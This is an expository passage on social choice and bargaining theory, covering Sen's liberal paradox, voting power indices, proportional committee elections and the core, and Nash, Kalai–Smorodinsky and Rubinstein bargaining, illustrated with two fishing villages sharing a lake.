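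### Deciding one's own affairs

Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that a society should want individuals to have the power to settle some questions, though such power has so far looked like a defect. For example, if two states of society differ only in whether a certain person sleeps on her left side or her right, her preference should settle which is better. Sen's condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each be decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of alternatives.

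Arrow's conditions rule out giving a person the final say over even one pair of options, because field expansion would make that person a dictator. Sen showed that even without independence, and with acyclicity in place of a full ranking, no rule that accepts every preference profile can satisfy both minimal liberalism and the Pareto condition.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. Lewd gets to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so the collective ranking puts Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Prude gets to decide the same for himself, so it puts nobody reading it above Prude reading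 it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the collective ranking goes in a circle.

Sen concluded that unanimous preference should sometimes give way. Other writers object to the preferences themselves, since each man cares mainly about what the other reads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the conflict disappears if the rule has to deal only with tolerant preferences, but people most need rights when their neighbours are intolerant.

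A third reply is that the two men could make a deal. Prude agrees to read the book, Lewd agrees not to, and both end up better off than if Lewd had read it. Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may waive their rights in this way. But someone would have to check that Prude read the book, and most liberals would not accept that much intrusion for the sake of a Pareto improvement.

Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, attributes the cycle to information that Sen's condition discards. In the example, the rule never uses Lewd's preference between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, or Prude's between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it. It would therefore give the same result if both men had cyclic preferences. A rule that can't distinguish coherent preferences from cyclic ones will sometimes return a cycle, and Saari argues that independence causes the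 same problem in Arrow's theorem. This explains how the cycle arises, but it doesn't settle whether Lewd may read the book.

The most convincing reply may be that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. A right to read what I like means I may choose whether to read, but it needn't mean that my preference determines a ranking of whole states of society. On this account, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. The result is inefficient but not contradictory. This account is also closer to how norms work, since a community usually protects private choices by having no norm about them. The villages can let everyone paint their boats as they please, but they can't do the same with the catch, because a fish one person takes is no longer available to anyone else.

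### Voting weight and voting power

When a body gives its members unequal numbers of votes, those numbers can be a poor guide to each member's influence. From 1958, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the votes in favour from the other states totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of those states had an even number of votes.

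Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain the two main ways to measure influence under such a rule. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed one in 1946. If every member votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin, a member's power is the probability that the others' votes split so that its own vote decides the outcome. The *Banzhaf index*, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised independently in 1965, divides each member's power by the members' total power so that the shares add up to one.

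Luxembourg's vote never affects the outcome, so France's power depends on the 16 possible combinations of votes from the other four states. France decides the outcome when the yes votes among them total 8 or 10. That happens in three combinations where Germany and Italy both vote yes with at most one of the two middle-sized states, and in two where only one of them votes yes with both middle-sized states. France's power is therefore 5/16. Belgium decides the outcome only when the other states' yes votes total 10, which requires two large states and the Netherlands. There are three such combinations, so Belgium's power is 3/16. The six states' powers add up to 21/16, and dividing each by this total gives the Banzhaf shares.

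The *Shapley–Shubik index* of 1954 instead assumes that members join the yes side one at a time, with every order equally likely. The member whose arrival brings the total up to 12 is pivotal, and each member's index is the probability of being pivotal.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 5/21 (23.8%) | 7/30 (23.3%) |
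| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 3/21 (14.3%) | 3/20 (15.0%) |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things. Penrose's index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, an outcome that affects everybody. Shapley and Shubik treat a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners share, and estimate how much of it each voter can expect. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes don't divide up a prize. A vote over how to share a catch does, but Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone has a sound general theory of how more than two parties would bargain over the prize.

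Shares can also hide how much power each voter has. With three voters, each has a third of the total power under both majority rule and unanimity. But each voter has a 1/2 probability of deciding the outcome under majority rule and only 1/4 under unanimity, where a vote for change is decisive only if both other voters also vote for it.

Luxembourg was less powerless than textbooks suggest. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise, a weighted vote also needed the support of four of the six states, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth when only the three large states were in favour. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also tended to act together. If they chose their position by majority and cast their five votes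 as a bloc, Luxembourg's chance of deciding the outcome would rise from 0 to 3/16. Belgium's would stay at 3/16, and France's would rise from 5/16 to 6/16.

The United Nations Security Council has the opposite problem, since a few members have power far out of proportion to their number. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. If we ignore abstentions, this is the same as giving each permanent member seven votes and each of the other ten one vote, with a quota of 39, as the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* explains. A permanent member has a Banzhaf index of about 16.7%, against 1.65% for an elected member, a ratio of ten to one. The Shapley–Shubik figures are 19.6% and 0.19%, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, because an elected member is pivotal only if it joins exactly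 ninth, after all five permanent members. Before 1965 the Council had six elected members and required seven votes. According to the mathematics website Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the permanent members then had 98.7% of the total on the Shapley–Shubik index. They still have about 98%, so adding four elected seats barely reduced their share.

Political scientists such as Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis object that these indices ignore what the members want, as if governments voted by tossing coins. Two states that always agree will be on the winning side together more often than the indices imply, and a skilled diplomat can achieve more than a large bloc of votes. Felsenthal and Machover accept this but reply that the indices measure the power that comes from the rule alone, which is what people need to know when they write a constitution for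 disputes nobody can foresee. Equal power in this sense resembles equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee equal success. Researchers still use the indices for this purpose. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026), for example, identifies changes to the present thresholds that would raise the proportion of winning coalitions from 13.2% to 20.8% while changing each state's Shapley–Shubik index by less than 3.5%.

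The reply is a good defence of the indices as a tool for design, but the lake example shows that equal power in this sense may mean little in practice. If the other 999 villagers voted by tossing coins, anyone in A or B would have about a 2.5% chance of deciding a majority vote. But the villages disagree about every division, and A loses every time. Treating each village as a single voter gives a more realistic answer. B then has all the power as long as the threshold is 700 votes or fewer. At 701, the two villages have equal power, even though each person's vote still has the same weight.

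### What a like-minded minority can claim

According to the proportional view, something has gone wrong when the same people lose every vote. The utilitarian defence of majority rule is that everyone can expect to gain from the procedure overall, even if they lose some votes. A permanent minority loses without ever gaining, yet the majority expects the minority to follow the norms and help enforce them. Members of the minority have as good a claim as anyone to live under some norms they would have chosen. Giving them a share that matches their numbers meets this claim without letting them rule the majority.

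Majority rule can leave a large minority with nothing if it treats each decision separately. Suppose 100 people elect a council of ten by marking every candidate they approve of. Sixty people approve of the same ten candidates, and the other forty approve of a different ten. If the ten candidates with the most approvals win, the sixty take all ten seats, because each seat is decided 60 to 40 regardless of who has won the others. The result would be the same if the minority had 49 people.

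In 2017 the computer scientist Haris Aziz and colleagues set out conditions that such a council should meet. With n voters and k seats, a group needs n/k voters to deserve one seat, or ten people in this example. *Justified representation* requires that if at least n/k voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of them approves of a winner. The council that gives the forty no seats fails this test, but one seat would be enough to pass it. *Extended justified representation* is stronger and requires that if a group is large enough to deserve ℓ seats and its members all approve of the same ℓ or more candidates, at least one member approves of at least ℓ winners. The forty all approve of the same ten people, so they can claim four seats under this condition.

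The *core* drops the requirement that members of a group agree on the same candidates. A council is in the core if no group of voters could use its share of the seats to elect candidates whom every one of its members prefers. More exactly, nobody can find a group S and a set of candidates T such that

|S| ≥ |T| · n/k

and everyone in S approves of more candidates in T than on the council. (The bars stand for the number of members.) In the example, the sixty can claim six seats and the forty can claim four, so the council has to be split six to four.

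The difference matters when people's interests overlap only in part. Suppose that 30 of the 100 voters fall into three sets of ten. One set approves of Ann and Bea, another of Bea and Cal, and the third of Cal and Ann. Each set also approves of one candidate whom nobody else supports. If those three candidates are on the council and Ann, Bea and Cal are not, each of the thirty has one approved winner, and they have no complaint under extended justified representation. But Ann, Bea and Cal would take up the same three seats and give each of the thirty two approved winners, so the council is not in the core.

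### Whether every group can have its share at once

A condition as strong as the core might be impossible to meet, because satisfying one group could leave another with a complaint. Majority voting on the closed seasons has this problem, since no choice is stable. For nine years nobody knew whether the core could also be empty. In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) still called this a central open question in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, and proved that a council in the core exists when voters cast at most seven different ballots.

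In September the same three researchers, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the core is never empty, whatever the numbers of voters, candidates and seats. The proof is too recent for other mathematicians to have scrutinized it much, but a project using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has verified the theorem for the quota n/k.

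Their proof uses imaginary payments. Each voter has a budget of 1, pays some of it to winners she approves of, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet three conditions:

- No voter pays any winner more than she keeps in reserve.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.

If such payments exist, the council is in the core. Suppose a group S would rather have the candidates T. Let each member pay the sitting winners in T what she paid them before, and pay her reserve to each newcomer in T she approves of. She approves of more candidates in T than on the council, so T contains an approved newcomer for every approved winner she gives up, plus at least one more. Each of these newcomers gets at least as much from her as any winner did, and the extra one accounts for her reserve, so she pays at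 least 1. The whole group therefore pays at least |S|. But each sitting winner receives at most n/k and each newcomer receives less than n/k, so the total is less than |T| · n/k. Hence |S| < |T| · n/k, and the group is too small to claim |T| seats.

The council split six to four passes this test. Each of the sixty divides her budget into seven equal parts, one for each of her six winners and one in reserve. The supporters of a losing candidate on their list then hold 60/7, or about 8.6, in reserve, which is below the quota of ten. Each of the forty divides hers into five equal parts, so the supporters of a losing candidate on their list hold 40/5 = 8, also below the quota. With a split of seven to three, each of the forty would have to keep at least a quarter of her budget, so the supporters of a losing candidate on their list would hold at least ten in reserve, and the forty would have a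 justified complaint.

Dividing budgets equally in this way corresponds to a rule that the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. The rule counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/3 and so on, and picks the council with the highest total. With suitable tie-breaking, it finds a council in the core for up to eight seats, but in larger councils equal payments can give some winner more than the quota. Becker and Peters's team solved this by choosing the council and the payments together, using a formula that scores more even payments higher, within the conditions they must meet. They showed that whenever a losing candidate's supporters have n/k or more in reserve, swapping that candidate onto the council improves the score, so the best-scoring council leaves no such candidate out. A search that makes one swap at a time also reaches a council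 in the core within a reasonable number of steps.

This answers a serious worry about the proportional view, at least when all seats count the same and voters simply approve or disapprove. Nobody needs to draw up an official list of minorities, because the ballots determine which groups have a claim, and all the claims can be met together. This doesn't prove that the groups deserve what they claim.

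### Ten seasons on the lake

The same idea applies to the villages if they plan ten seasons together and each season follows either A's preferred norm or B's. With 1,000 villagers and ten seasons, every 100 people are owed one season. A's norm therefore applies in three seasons and B's in seven, whereas majority rule would give B all ten.

Giving each village a proportional say in the norm is a separate aim from giving it a proportional share of the fish, and whether the first achieves the second depends on which norms the villages prefer. If A prefers the 60–40 division and B prefers equal shares per head, A gets 39 a season on average and B gets 61. If each village would take the whole catch in the seasons when it chooses the norm, A averages 30 and B averages 70, the same as equal shares per head. Taking turns may also be wasteful. If extra fish are worth less to people who already have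 plenty, both villages would be better off with a steady 39 and 61 than with good and bad years.

A majoritarian will object that in three seasons out of ten, 700 people have to live under a norm they reject because 300 people like it. If each person gets one point for each season under the norm she prefers, ten seasons of B's norm score 7,000, while the proportional plan scores 7 × 700 + 3 × 300 = 5,800. The majoritarian can also say that majorities usually change from one issue to the next, so most people who lose today will win on something else.

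The point about changing majorities is a good one where majorities do change, but on the lake they don't. The proportional plan also doesn't count anyone in A for more than anyone in B. It satisfies anonymity as fully as majority rule does, but applies equal treatment to the whole series of decisions, while the majoritarian applies it to each season separately.

The comparison of scores depends on treating someone's tenth favourable season as worth as much as her first. On Thiele's scale of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, seven seasons for B and three for A give the highest total. But other scales give other answers, so this isn't an independent argument for proportionality. If the value of favourable seasons grows with the square root of their number, the total is highest when A gets two. If we count fish, every plan has the same total, so majority rule has no advantage. The proportional view has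 to rest on the claim that a lasting minority is owed some say over the norms it lives under.

That claim is harder to apply when one decision affects the others. If 100 villagers wanted to use nets fine enough to catch every young fish, a proportional plan would give them one season, and there might be nothing to catch in later seasons. The villages could ban such nets before they share out the seasons, but they would need another rule for deciding on the ban.

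## How a bargain turns fallbacks into shares

The ten-season plan that divides the catch 39 to 61 on average would give village A less than the 40 its pond yields, so A would do better to refuse. Bargaining theory models how such fallbacks affect what the parties agree to.

### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without consent, so the worst either can do to the other is walk away. Both rank gambles by expected utility. If two agreements are feasible, so is a coin toss between them, which gives each person an expected utility halfway between those of the two agreements. The set of feasible utility pairs is therefore *convex*, meaning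 it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

A solution has to pick one point from every such set. Nash's conditions amount to four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: no other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
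- *Independence*: if some agreements become unavailable but the one that the solution picks is still available, the solution still picks it.

Nash's independence condition deals with changes in the list of options, while Arrow's deals with changes in people's rankings. Nash defended his condition by saying that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the alternatives. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. One can also read the axioms as instructions to an arbitrator, in which case symmetry is a requirement of impartiality.

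Only one solution satisfies all four axioms. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its fallback, it picks the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u stands for each party's utility from the agreement and d for its utility from the fallback.

### Why the axioms lead to a product

Scale invariance lets us set both fallbacks to 0 and choose units so that the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If (2.5, 0.3) were feasible, for example, then the point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) towards it, (1.15, 0.93), would be feasible too. Its product is about 1.07, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

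The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set, symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency then requires (1, 1). The original set still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack barter nine small objects without money. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by ten, every trade's product also rises tenfold, so the same trade still has the highest product. Maximising the sum of the gains with these rescaled utilities would instead give Jack everything except perhaps the pen, which would now have the same utility for both. Unlike the sum, the product can be maximised without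 comparing one person's units with another's.

### What the pond is worth

With fallbacks of 40 and 0, the villages maximise (a − 40)b, where a and b are their catches and add up to 100. The product is 800 at 60–40, 900 at 70–30 and 800 again at 80–20, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. Without the pond, each would get 50, so the pond adds 20 to A's share, half of what it would yield, even though nobody fishes there under the agreement. Each person in A gets more than five times as much fish as each person in B. The axioms imply this split, but whether it is just is a separate question.

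When utility is the value of the catch, the general formula is

a = 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2

as long as this leaves both villages with a positive share. A therefore gains as much from a fall in B's fallback as from an equal rise in its own.

The result also depends on each party's attitude to risk. Suppose B's people are cautious because they are poor, and their utility is the square root of their catch. The product (a − 40)√b is then largest when A gets 80 and B gets 20. Diminishing returns favoured whoever had less fish when we added up utilities, but here they reduce B's share by a third, because a village that badly needs some fish will give up a lot to avoid the risk of getting none.

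### When parties can choose their threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties that can harm each other. In this model, each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the fallbacks. Each party then demands a certain utility. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

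Suppose B could break the dam that holds A's pond. This would destroy the pond's yield of 40 and cost B 10 in damaged boats. Suppose A could burn nets worth 30 to B, at a cost to itself of 5. The formula gives these divisions, with A's share first:

| | B makes no threat | B threatens the dam |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 70–30 | 55–45 |
| **A threatens the nets** | 82.5–17.5 | 67.5–32.5 |

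Threatening the nets gets A 12.5 more whatever B does, and threatening the dam gets B 15 more whatever A does. Both villages therefore make their threats, then settle on 67.5 for A and 32.5 for B without carrying them out. In this example, a threat benefits the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would damage the other side more. A party's *threat advantage* is the extra share it gets because disagreement would hurt the others more. The pond gives A such an advantage even without threats of violence, but B's ability to do damage has now offset part of it.

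B might not actually break the dam if the talks failed, since it would lose 10 and gain nothing. Nash assumed that parties are bound to carry out their threats. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) points out that parties can in principle choose whether to make such a commitment, and extends the model to include that choice. If neither village could bind itself, neither would have a reason to carry out these costly threats, and the fallbacks would return to 40 and 0. The ability to harm therefore brings a larger share only if the other side believes the threat would be carried out.

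At the stage where parties make demands, almost any division can be stable. If A demands 60 and B demands 40, neither can gain by changing its demand alone. Nash dealt with this problem by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for slightly more then brings a slightly larger gain, but also a slightly higher risk of losing all of it. A party with less to lose has more reason to take that risk, so on the lake demands settle where the two gains are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the result approaches the one that maximises the product. The RAND version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two independent ways of reaching the solution, one from axioms and the other from a negotiation model of this kind.

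With more than two parties, some of them can threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) give axioms under which such a threat limits the possible agreements but isn't subtracted from anyone's utility as a fallback is. Suppose three villages have no ponds and can share 100. Maximising the product of their shares gives each a third. If two of them could leave and share 60 however they liked, nothing would change, because they already get about 67 between them. If they could share 80, the agreement would have to give them at least 80, and the division would become 40, 40 and 20. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every set of players choose a joint threat and derives a settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player its average contribution over all joining orders. The Shapley–Shubik index does the same for votes.

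### Unequal weights

If the parties differ in more than their fallbacks, one can give up symmetry. The *weighted Nash solution*, as Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, define it for fallbacks of 0, raises each party's utility to the power of its weight. With other fallbacks, it maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where the weights add up to 1. On the lake, this divides the gain of 60 in proportion to the weights. If we use population shares of 0.3 and 0.7, A gets 40 + 18 = 58 and B gets 42.

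B's larger population therefore makes up for only part of A's advantage. Without the pond, the same weights would give A 30, so the pond adds 28 to A's share, compared with 20 under equal weights. No choice of weights can bring A below 40, because the weights affect only how the villages divide the gain from agreement.

The weights may represent skill, patience or numbers of people. Patience matters because a party that can wait longer gets more in Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. As for numbers, if all 1,000 villagers bargained separately and each had a veto, the ordinary Nash solution would give each person a gain of 0.06. A's 300 people would then have 58 between them, the same as under the population weights.

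The weighted Nash solution can match any division that gives both villages more than their fallbacks, if we choose the weights to fit. So saying that A got 64 because its bargaining weight was 0.4 explains nothing unless we can measure the weight in some other way, such as by counting people or seeing how long each village can hold out.

Nakada and Nakamura study bargaining when it is hard to settle on a single set of weights. One of their solutions ranks one agreement above another only if every plausible set of weights favours it. If A's weight could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, this leaves all divisions that give A between 58 and 70. Nash's solution picks a single division, but a range may be the most anyone could honestly defend for two villages.

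### What a lost option should cost

Now suppose that neither village has a pond and B's boats can't bring home more than 50. The feasible set is now limited by u₂ ≤ 50 as well as u₁ + u₂ ≤ 100. Nash's solution was (50, 50) without the new limit, and this agreement is still available, so by independence the solution doesn't change.

Many people have found this hard to accept. Nakada and Nakamura cite the economist William Thomson, who asked why a compromise shouldn't move against a party when all the lost options favoured it. B could call half the lake a large concession when it might have had 100, but with the limit, half is the most it could get.

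Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get while the other still receives its fallback. With the limit, the largest gains are 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets twice as much as B, and the result is about (66.7, 33.3).

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence with *monotonicity*. Suppose that for every utility one party might demand, the most the other could get stays the same or rises. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up worse off. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose villages A and B can choose one of three norms, with utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or alternate between them. Nash's solution picks the last norm. If new nets change that norm's utilities to (100, 70), B can still get at least as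 much as before for any demand by A, because the villages can alternate between norms. But Nash's solution picks (100, 70), which leaves B worse off by 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the villages alternate between norms and each gets about 76.9.

The *egalitarian solution*, which Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. It satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. On the original lake, with no ponds and no limit on the boats, doubling all of B's utility numbers changes only the units, yet equal gains then require A to get about 66.7 fish and B about 33.3. The solution therefore makes sense only if we can compare the villages' utilities.

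| Solution | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity | Result when B can get at most 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no | 50–50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes | 66.7–33.3 |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes | 50–50 |

All three solutions give 70–30 when A has its pond and there is no limit on B's boats, so choosing among them matters less here than deciding whether to count the pond. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems plausible as a prediction where people justify their demands by what they have given up, but it is harder to defend as advice to an arbitrator, because B's people don't need less food when their boats are small.

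### Where bargaining and social choice part

The equal count in which utility was the logarithm of a person's catch gave A 30 and B 70. The weighted Nash solution with population weights maximises something very similar, as we can see by taking the logarithm of the product:

0.3 ln(a − 40) + 0.7 ln b.

If we don't subtract A's fallback of 40, the maximum is again at 30 and 70, so the subtraction accounts for the whole difference between that division and 58–42.

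A bargain must depend on fallbacks, though a social ranking of norms need not. When A has the pond, the Nash product is 900 for a 70–30 division and 500 for an equal one, so 70–30 ranks higher. Without the pond, the products are 2,100 and 2,500, so the equal division ranks higher. The villagers' preferences between the two divisions are the same in both cases, so Arrow's independence condition would require the same collective ranking. Bargaining violates that condition because it takes account of a third option, no agreement, which nobody wants.

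Nash's solution is still consistent, because it always ranks agreements by the product of the parties' gains. Building on earlier results, Nakada and Nakamura show when a solution always picks the best agreements according to a single complete and transitive ranking of the parties' gains. An efficient and continuous solution does this exactly when it satisfies a version of Nash's independence that allows ties. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has no such ranking, because it picks (50, 50) over (66.7, 33.3) when B's boats are large and does the opposite when they are small.

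Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that both solutions fail a stricter test of consistency that also covers gambles. If two fishers want the only licence equally and get nothing without it, both solutions prefer a coin toss to giving the licence to either fisher outright. A group that ranks gambles by expected utility can't have that preference, which is why Diamond objected to Harsanyi. Peitler and Schlag say this conflict is well known.

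They then look for rules that pass the test and have the group rank gambles by expected utility. The rules must also satisfy anonymity and a strong Pareto condition: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, and somebody strictly prefers x, then x is collectively better. They also consider two limits on what the ranking may depend on. Both refer to the *menu*, the set of currently feasible options. Their version of Arrow's independence requires the ranking to ignore people's preferences about anything outside the menu. *Menu independence* requires that removing an option from the menu not change how the group ranks the rest.

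No rule satisfies all of these conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken either independence or menu independence. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some option or lottery from that set. If menu independence applies only to the removal of comparable options, the only remaining rule scores each person's worst option on the menu 0 and their best 1, then adds up everyone's scores. If independence instead requires the rule to ignore only preferences about comparable options outside the menu, the only remaining rule sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best conceivable options, whether or not they are feasible now. Both results require at least 2n + 4 conceivable options, where n is the number of people.

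Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by the menu for bargaining, where the menu contains only agreements that everyone finds at least as good as the fallback. They recommend scaling by all conceivable options for public policy, so that successive decisions are consistent. On the lake, with all 1,000 villagers as the agents, the policy rule gives B the whole catch, as the 0-to-1 scale did. The bargaining rule allows only divisions that give A at least 40, and selects the one that gives A exactly 40 and B 60. A's pond keeps it from doing worse than its fallback, but B gets the entire gain from cooperation because it has more people.

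### A bargaining solution without a taste for coin tosses

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, starts from the bargaining side instead. He keeps scale invariance and efficiency, and adds two axioms about gambles:

- *No benefit of randomisation*: if the solution picks an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it still picks it when they are available.
- *Convexity*: if lotteries are available and the solution picks two agreements, it also picks every lottery between them.

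Nash's solution, extended to cases without lotteries, violates the first of these axioms. If the only possible agreements are (100, 20) and (20, 100), it picks both. Once the parties can toss a coin, it picks only the toss, which gives each of them 60 on average.

Peitler's solution may pick several agreements at once, so he weakens symmetry to require only that the set of chosen agreements be symmetric when the problem is. He also weakens Nash's independence, so that it applies only when the loss of options leaves each party's best possible outcome unchanged. These six axioms imply the *relative utilitarian solution*, which maximises the sum

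u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂

where utilities start from 0 at the fallback and m is the highest utility each party could get from any agreement.

To allow for unequal bargaining power, Peitler drops symmetry and multiplies each term by a weight. He then needs two more axioms, which refer to an imaginary ideal point where every party gets its best outcome. *Continuity* requires that we can mix any rejected agreement with this ideal point in some proportion that makes the mixture exactly as good as the chosen agreements. *Independence*, which has yet another meaning here, requires that if two agreements tie for best, they still tie after we mix both with the ideal point in the same proportion.

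These solutions are consistent about risk, but they give odd results for the lake. If the two villages are the parties and have equal weights, every division that gives A between 40 and 100 ties. If A's weight is slightly more than half, A gets the whole catch, and if it is slightly less, A gets only its fallback. The weighted Nash solution changes gradually with power, while these solutions jump between the two extremes unless utilities have diminishing returns.

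Peitler's best argument against Nash's solution uses a case in which two people want an indivisible object and care only about who ends up with it. They can use a randomising device that destroys the object with probability c. Under Nash's solution, they would use the device for any c below 1, even 0.99, because giving the object to either person outright makes the product of their gains zero. They would never use it under the relative utilitarian solution. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in more than 94.5% of cases.

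The argument is convincing for an arbitrator who can impose a decision but weaker for a negotiation, where a party that gains nothing from an agreement has no reason to sign it. Peitler himself proves that no two-player game has exactly the relative utilitarian agreements as its stable outcomes in every bargaining problem. Suppose a game has one stable outcome that gives everything to A and another that gives everything to B. A's strategy in the first must leave B with nothing whatever B does, since otherwise B would change its behaviour, and B's strategy in the second must do the same to A. If each village plays the strategy that wins it everything, neither can improve its position alone, so this outcome is also stable, although both get only their fallbacks. Peitler does construct a game that works for the relative utilitarian agreements that leave every party strictly better off than its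 fallback, provided at least one exists.

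## How the procedure of a negotiation favours some participants

The bargaining solutions in the last section depend only on the parties' utilities and fallbacks. But parties with identical fallbacks can end up with very different shares, depending on who makes the first offer, how long each side can wait, how many people have to agree and how well each side bargains.

### Patience

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled a negotiation as a series of alternating offers. This example ignores the pond at first, so both villages get nothing until they agree. Village A proposes a division of the catch, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, it makes the next offer, and the villages keep taking turns until one accepts. To each village, fish that arrive one round later are worth only a fraction of the same fish now. This fraction is the village's *discount factor*, and a more patient village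 has a higher one.

Write d₁ for A's discount factor and d₂ for B's. Let x be the share A gets when A proposes, and y the share B gets when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, it can get y a round later, which is worth d₂y today. A therefore has to offer B exactly that much:

1 − x = d₂y

By the same reasoning, when B proposes it has to leave A with d₁x:

1 − y = d₁x

Combining the two equations gives A's share as the first proposer:

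x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

If A makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.95 to B's 0.90, A gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. If B made the first offer, A would still get about 66%, so most of A's advantage comes from its patience. If both discount factors are 0.90, the first proposer gets only about 53%.

A could try to do better by announcing that it will refuse anything below 99%. But if B then offered 98%, A would gain by accepting, so B has no reason to believe the announcement. Rubinstein therefore allowed only strategies that each party would still want to follow at every stage of the talks, whatever had happened before. He proved that such strategies lead to a single division.

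To see why, let M be the largest share A could get as proposer under any such strategies. When B proposes, waiting is worth at most d₁M to A, so B can get at least 1 − d₁M. When A proposes, B will therefore refuse anything below d₂(1 − d₁M), so M is at most 1 − d₂(1 − d₁M). Rearranging shows that M can't exceed the x in the formula. The same argument shows that A's smallest possible share as proposer can't be below x. The prospect of delay determines the villages' shares, even though they agree on the first offer.

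The form of the cost matters a great deal, as Rubinstein's version with a fixed cost for each round shows. Suppose every refusal costs A 1 unit of fish and B 2 units, and suppose A gets x out of 100 when it proposes. When B proposes, it has to leave A with x − 1, which is what A would get by refusing. If B refuses A's offer, it can therefore expect 100 − (x − 1) − 2 = 99 − x. A only has to offer B that amount, so A can keep x + 1. This contradicts the assumption that A gets x, unless A already gets the whole catch. If the costs are the other way round, B gets 99 and A gets 1, even though A proposes first. Such a small difference in costs probably wouldn't decide everything in practice, which is a reason to trust the direction of these predictions more than their size.

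Patience also gives a meaning to the weights in the weighted Nash solution. Suppose the villages can exchange offers more and more quickly. Let r be the rate at which a party loses value by waiting, so that its discount factor over an interval of length t is e^(−rt). For very short intervals, 1 − d₂ is close to r₂t and 1 − d₁d₂ is close to (r₁ + r₂)t. A's share therefore approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

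regardless of who proposes first. The weighted Nash solution gives the same division if this fraction is A's weight. With the discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, A's weight is about 0.67. The economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky worked out this link in 1986. The cost of delay therefore offers one way to measure the weights independently of the agreement.

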